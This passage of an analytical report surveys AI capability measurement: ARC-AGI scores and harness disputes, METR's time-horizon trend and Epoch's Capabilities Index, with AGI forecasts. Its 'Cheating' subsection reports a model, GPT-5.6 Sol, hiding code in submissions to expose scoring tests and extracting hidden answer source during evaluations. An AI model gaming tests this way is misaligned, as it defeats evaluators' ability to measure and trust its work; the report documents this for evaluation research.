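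| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a small game without instructions | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% at release; 30% in July 2026; 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with a different setup |

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, tried large numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Language models grew enormously in those years without getting much better at the puzzles. Two newer methods worked. Some competitors let a network keep training on each puzzle's own examples during the test, and OpenAI built "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Models that answer without such reasoning were still doing poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026.

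ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder for reasoning models in particular. ARC Prize (2025) reported launch scores of 0% for ordinary language models and single digits for public reasoning systems. Chollet had guessed that o3 would score under 30%, and it scored about 3%.

In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the goal is. The player has to experiment, work out how things behave and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to get there. ARC Prize counts the actions used on each level and compares them with a baseline from human testers:

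score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels carry more weight, and credit for beating the baseline is capped.

Squaring the ratio produces a floor effect. A system that finished every level of every game but used twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. In games with five levels, a system that finished just the first level of each, using about 3.7 times the baseline, would score about 0.5%. The best score at release, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was also about 0.5%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on these games and 97.5% on the 2019 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

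### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it passes each frame of the game to the model, sends the model's action back to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see. The same model can therefore get very different scores with different harnesses.

ARC Prize at first used a minimal setup because people can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, as had happened in early tests. A harness that researchers at Duke University built after studying a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

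OpenAI thought the minimal setup went too far. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

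ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories, using features that the model's own developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for OpenAI's model at three of the six levels of reasoning effort it tested:

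| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning off, Astra did far better in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this result. It also points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. There should be little reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so Astra's gain in that setting probably comes mostly from a better record of the game so far.

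The Standard score is better for comparing models and for tracking progress since March, and a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is very fast. But for judging whether AI can do the task at all, the best general-purpose setup should count. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the minimal interface. However, its human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison in that respect. The adapter also doesn't depend on anyone's study of particular games, as the Duke harness does.

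A failure in a minimal harness is weaker evidence than it looks. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with the official 30.16%. This is the vendor's own figure and may come from different games. If it is even roughly right, a better harness would have let AI do much of what the official score suggested was beyond it in July.

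### Using a low score to argue against AGI by 2030

In April 2025 a forum post predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would not exist and would not be imminent. The author gave over a dozen reasons, starting with how badly the best models did on ARC-AGI puzzles. In the discussion below the post, the author argued that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly a flat line at zero. Only a couple of reasoning models had scored above zero, and they scored below 5%.

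One commenter replied that people often choose benchmark tasks because current systems fail at them, so we learn little from a poor result a few weeks after release. The author answered that the timing shouldn't matter, because a system that could really generalise would do well on new puzzles whenever they appeared.

That answer is right about April 2025. The models lacked an ability that ordinary people have, so none of them was AGI in ARC Prize's sense. The zero scores of plain language models were also decent evidence that making those models bigger would not be enough.

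ARC-AGI-2's low scores at release don't help us judge whether AGI will arrive by 2030. ARC Prize's design guideline was "easy for humans, hard for AI", and it would not have released the benchmark if the best systems could already solve the puzzles. A low score at release was therefore almost certain whether AGI was three years away or fifty, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The earlier flat line of scores also came mainly from older kinds of models, so it contained almost no information about how fast reasoning models, which had only just begun to score, would improve.

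Another commenter did look at the reasoning models, whose scores had risen from 0.8% to 4% in about a year. That is a fivefold increase in the odds (the chance of solving a puzzle divided by the chance of failing). If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 90% a little over three years later, in 2028. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but these suggested a high score well before 2030, and systems passed 90% in July 2026.

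The author had also said that several more years without a high score would be a sign of slow progress, but that did not happen. It doesn't follow that AGI will exist by 2030, because the author had said that even a perfect score would show only incremental progress, and the other reasons in the post have to be judged separately.

### Why a near-perfect score is not AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9%. Each game is small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, while much of what people learn to do is open-ended. Learning these games efficiently is evidence of a general ability, but it doesn't show that Astra can learn any skill a person can.

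The foundation also conceded that it had been wrong to expect AI to need many more actions than people even when it could finish a game. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

A sceptic may reasonably ask whether any result would ever count as evidence of human-level AGI. ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target by definition, and it has released a harder test each time systems did well on the previous one. In the 2025 forum discussion, a commenter accused Chollet of shifting the goalposts. In 2019 he presented his puzzles as a measure of human-like general intelligence, but once systems were solving them he described them as the most basic test possible.

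Chollet has a good defence for replacing the tests. He said in 2019 that he planned to keep adding tasks, and replacing the tests follows from his definition. If developers can practise for a test, a high score may again reflect skill gained from practice. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, by accident or design, as companies trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written as numbers, the model's reasoning used ARC's number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *PotARCin* (2026) pursues a related doubt about whether a model that solves a 2019 puzzle has learned a rule it can apply to closely related cases.

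Each version came with a falsifiable claim that AI systems of the time could not do its tasks, and each time later systems could. The criterion is provisional in that sense. But ARC Prize has not said how long designers must search without finding an easy task that defeats AI before it would accept that AGI has arrived, so no score can overturn its position. It could commit to a test in advance. For example, it could give its game designers a year, try every candidate game on members of the public and on the best AI system, and accept that AGI has arrived if no game that most people finish defeats the AI.

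For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and open-ended innovation, neither of which ordinary people find easy. If designers turn to these because they have run out of tasks that people find easy and AI fails, the condition Chollet set in 2024 will be nearly met, however AI scores on the new tests.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks AGI could plausibly arrive around the time of some future "ARC-AGI-6". His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that generalisation is a single ability. A system might learn an unfamiliar video game well and still be a poor temporary office worker. If so, solving even a long series of puzzle sets would be little evidence that a system could do most jobs.

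### How long hard tests last

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 lasted 16 months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months if the adapter score counts, though scores on the Standard harness can still improve. The shorter lifetimes suggest that puzzles easy for people but hard for AI are becoming more difficult to find. They may also reflect greater effort, since the prize money rose from $20,000 in 2020 to more than $1 million in 2024.

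Tests that are hard for people have not lasted much longer. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Saturation took 14 months, slightly less than for ARC-AGI-2. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and the corrected one in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43.

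GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find online, lasted longer. Burnham dates it from the end of 2023 and thinks it took about two years to saturate, even though reasoning models appeared in that time. Most benchmarks now last only months, and even very good ones tend to last only a year or two.

How hard a task is for people has been a poor guide to how long AI will take to master it. Puzzles that take a member of the public five minutes remained beyond AI for about as long as problems that would defeat most mathematicians. Treating a low score on a new test as evidence against AGI within five years assumes that the test will last longer than almost every recent one.

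## METR's time horizon for software tasks

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, a single one rarely shows a long trend. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gets around this by measuring the difficulty of every task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

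### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

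METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't dominate. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length. In terms of odds, the curve is:

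odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are one to one. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86. On 24-minute tasks, which are a fifth as long as its horizon, its odds are about four to one. It therefore succeeds 80% of the time, which makes 24 minutes its 80% horizon. On ten-hour tasks it succeeds 20% of the time. This β is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

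The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025, which is almost 12 doublings. On the fitted trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers also read samples of failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already not worked accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1.

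### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that release. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, so some of these rows are slightly too high.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
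|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |
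| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11 to over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |

The doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. Horizons double every 196 days in the trend from 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. They double every 131 days in the trend from 2023, or sevenfold a year, and every 89 days in the trend from 2024, or 17-fold a year.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. On the original set, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 became steeper although the models had not changed.

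*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the fastest rate. It uses 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether each doubling of task length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include models whose horizons were still in that easier range.

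But horizons kept growing quickly after that stretch. They rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. The easy stretch therefore can't explain all of the acceleration since 2019.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizable share of spending on computation and so can't grow much faster than total spending. Even with this slowdown, the median forecast is three years to AGI.

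A doubling time of about four months seems best supported for the next year or two. For forecasts of five years or more, the seven-month rate deserves more weight because it is the only one measured over a period that long.

### From a trend to a date

The best argument for forecasting from this trend is that errors in the horizons barely affect its slope. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate stays about the same. Even if all the horizons are ten times too long, correcting them delays any milestone by only 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the seven-month rate. The trend also held through six years of large changes in how developers build models, and an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours,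 and got dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and make it much faster. On this view, horizons only have to be long enough in software and machine learning for AI systems to build better AI systems, which could then learn other kinds of work.

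The difficulty is deciding what time horizon would be long enough for transformative AI. The table below extrapolates from 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, to tasks of one month, one year and three years of full-time work.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years (March 2027) | 1.1 years (June 2027) | 2.0 years (April 2028) |
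| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years (January 2028) | 2.3 years (September 2028) | 4.1 years (June 2030) |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years (June 2028) | 2.9 years (March 2029) | 5.0 years (May 2031) |

All nine dates are too late if Mythos Preview's true horizon was longer than 16 hours. If it was 64 hours, each date should be two doubling times earlier.

METR's data don't show which row matters for transformative AI. If a research project splits into pieces that each take a person a week, an AI system might do most of the project with a horizon well under a month. If running a research programme takes judgement that people develop over many years, even a three-year horizon might be too short. Cotra's compute forecast was similarly sensitive to her choice of effective horizon length.

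The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are near the early end of the table. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Many people revised their forecasts after METR published a different kind of study on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

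If such help cut a four-month doubling time to two months, seven doublings would take 14 months, and AI systems could do year-long tasks by about July 2027. But this may count the same speed-up twice, because help from AI models may be part of the reason horizons already double faster than they did before 2024. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks shorter forecasts are justified but disagrees with the AI Futures Project about 2027. He puts the chance of superintelligence that fully automates AI research that year somewhat below 50%.

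### Few long tasks and rough human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were an extremely small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

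*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much these weaknesses matter. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although some lengths come from very few attempts. It also ignores failed attempts. Apart from the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts in the original study. Taking failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in task lengths as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

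None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which take about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. So Witkin's objection is a good reason not to take any particular horizon literally, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

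### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Software can score them, they don't involve negotiating or coordinating with anyone, and few of them tightly limit resources or penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues noted these differences and tried to measure their effect by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

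This suggests that AI systems reach a given milestone later on messier tasks but still progress towards it. However, even the messier tasks in the set had clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the comparison can't show how AI systems would perform in an office where nobody has yet decided what the task is.

How long a task takes also depends on the person's background knowledge. METR had contractors fix some problems in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The AI systems' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks may therefore correspond to work that an experienced employee does in one to three hours.

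Data from inside companies now allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's real research tasks:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend, though it starts much lower. If this trend continued, OpenAI's agents would reach month-long tasks in about mid-2029 and year-long tasks near the end of 2030, about two years later than METR's data imply with a four-month doubling time.

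In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He emphasises the 80% success level, at which OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly. The same rough fit supports his argument, since the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. But the data include no tasks under two hours, so both figures are little better than guesses.

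Success rates also varied a lot by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. An average time horizon can be long even when one step still needs a person.

### Success half the time, in one field

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% standard because an employee who failed at half of all assignments would not last long. He says that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI.

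METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the original study, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It can't check this yet, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the curve used earlier held at those rates, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about three hours at 80%, half an hour at 95% and five minutes at 99%. At the four-month doubling rate, its 95% horizon would take about 20 months to grow from half an hour to 16 hours.

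The delay matters less when failures are easy to spot. A company could have an AI system attempt a programming task ten times and keep whichever version passes the tests, but this works only if the system sometimes succeeds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so further attempts would have helped with only some of the tasks it failed.

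METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends, though the length of the horizons differed between areas. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

A field whose horizons are a thousand times shorter than software's is ten doublings behind, which is less than two and a half years if horizons double every 89 days and almost six if they double every seven months. If transformative AI is defined as covering every valuable task, its date depends on the slowest field, which METR's main series doesn't measure. The lag matters much less for automated AI research, because METR chose tasks close to that work.

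### Whether long tasks add up to research

AI research includes choosing which problems to work on, and nobody can score that choice automatically. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

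Training may explain these results. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding, mathematics and METR's original tasks. If the abilities needed for research judgement improve more slowly, the horizon could reach a year without AI systems being able to run a research programme. But a poor result one year is weak evidence of a poor result the next, as the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

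METR has also tested AI on a full research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of progress by people and by AI. People need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run and started from an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

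METR calls the budget at which people and AI produce the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR's estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, the price of 22 hours of human work at its assumed wage of $150 an hour. AI systems were therefore already worth using for small improvements, but they ran out of good ideas sooner than people did. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and the estimates come from a single project that people had already made more than 20 times faster.

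Even excellent AI researchers would face the delays Ben Jones described, such as those caused by physical experiments and adoption, and the time horizon can't show how long these delays would last.

### Losing the upper bound

In 2025 the horizon was useful for ruling out very fast progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that Kwa and colleagues' study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Greenblatt (2025) used the horizon this way in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that a very fast year might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2.3 hours, with an upper limit of 4.7, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

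That conclusion depended on the upper limit, which rose to exactly eight hours when METR re-estimated GPT-5 on the new tasks in January 2026. Greenblatt was probably still right, but the evidence was weaker than it had looked.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR places a model's ability between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't. An upper limit therefore requires tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could set its upper limit. The interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from less than half that figure to more than five times it.

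A simplified example shows why the upper limit becomes unreliable before the lower one. If a model attempts 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and completes 70% of them, its 50% horizon is about 43 hours, using the same β as earlier. With only 31 tasks, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 86%, which corresponds to horizons from 19 to 130 hours. If it completed all 31, its horizon would still clearly be well above 16 hours, but it could be 200 hours or 2,000.

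Forecasts of the horizon have therefore become hard to score. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By 5 March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Mythos Preview passed the low end of her range in May. Her median can't be checked on the same tasks, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

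The 80% horizon should keep an upper limit for longer. Because it is about five times shorter, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, or about nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. Relatedly, Marcus says plenty of room is left on METR's tasks if one demands 80 or 95% success.

#### Cheating

In pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in early submissions to reveal the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

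The model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The difference is a factor of about 25, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Counting the attempts as failures could underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. But it is overrated if they count as successes, because a model can find the answer to an eight-hour task without being able to do the work. Adding longer tasks would not by itself solve this problem.

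#### The cost of longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The November update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people much longer than the original ones. This could restore an upper limit for a while, but calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of human work. Having three people each attempt 20 tasks of a month each would take about 10,000 hours, four times the total for all human attempts in the original study.

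METR can estimate how long tasks take people instead of timing them, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but the measure then depends more on guesses. Timing people doesn't work for the longest tasks, because if AI horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold while someone completed a year-long task.

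## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the problem of units

Building longer tasks is expensive, but researchers can also get a long trend by joining existing tests. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the paper's authors.

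No single test can compare GPT-4 with the models of late 2026, because the old tests are saturated and the new ones are far too hard for GPT-4. But if enough models have taken both an old test and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is. A chain of such overlaps makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

### How the index joins tests

Ho and colleagues give each model one number, its capability (C). They give each benchmark a difficulty (D) and a slope (α), and combine the three in a logistic function:

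expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

ln(odds) = α × (C − D)

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The approach comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

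The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the first ARC-AGI test and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 20% to 80% when the model gains about 13 index points. The same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace, leading models would cross that range in under a year on ARC-AGI and in more than two years on WeirdML.

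An invented example shows how the joining works:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 95% | 50% |
| Model C | Not taken | 73% |

Suppose we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The other values follow from the scores:

- On the easy test, a model's capability is the natural logarithm of its odds. That is about 1 for Model A and about 3 for Model B.
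- Model B scores 50% on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is also 3.
- Model A is 2 units below that difficulty, and its score of 27% corresponds to log odds of −1. The hard test's slope is therefore 0.5.
- Model C's score of 73% on the hard test corresponds to log odds of 1. With a slope of 0.5, that puts it 2 units above the difficulty, at 5.

The formula now predicts that Model C would score more than 99% on the easy test, which it never took.

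Five scores determine five unknowns here, so the fit is exact. Ho and colleagues had about 250 unknowns and 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so they looked for the values that best fit all the scores. They left out models with three or fewer scores, which would have excluded Model C. One result can't show whether a model is generally capable or just good at that test. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

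On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in results, but some of its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A single number doesn't show such differences; GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

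### What is arbitrary in the scale

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

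It therefore makes no sense to say that one model is some percentage more capable than another. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the public scale but 46% higher on the original one, where the two models scored 2.65 and 1.81. The ratio between two gaps in score is the same on both scales, so a gap that is twice as large as another on the original scale is also twice as large on the public one.

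According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index's absolute values are meaningless, but its scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics of the index dispute that the scale is linear.

### The frontier since GPT-4

With these anchors, one original unit equals about 24 public points, so GPT-4's original score of 1.60 becomes about 125. The other values below come from several editions of the index. A model's score can differ by a point or so between editions because Epoch AI re-estimates every model when it adds data.

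| Model | Release | Index | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 125 | Converted from the original scale |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
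| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Not given |

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models have since taken the top two places.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, it puts the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The best score in the table rose at a similar rate, by about 29 points in the two years from o1-mini to Astra.

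Ho and colleagues had found much the same speed-up by fitting two straight lines to the leading models' scores, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. The break fell in April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of the doubling they required to count an acceleration as detected. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the break needs support from other evidence.

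Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. It compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML. Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration, but the break in the index came five months before the first of them. Either the estimated date is somewhat wrong or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

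### The forecast for October 2028

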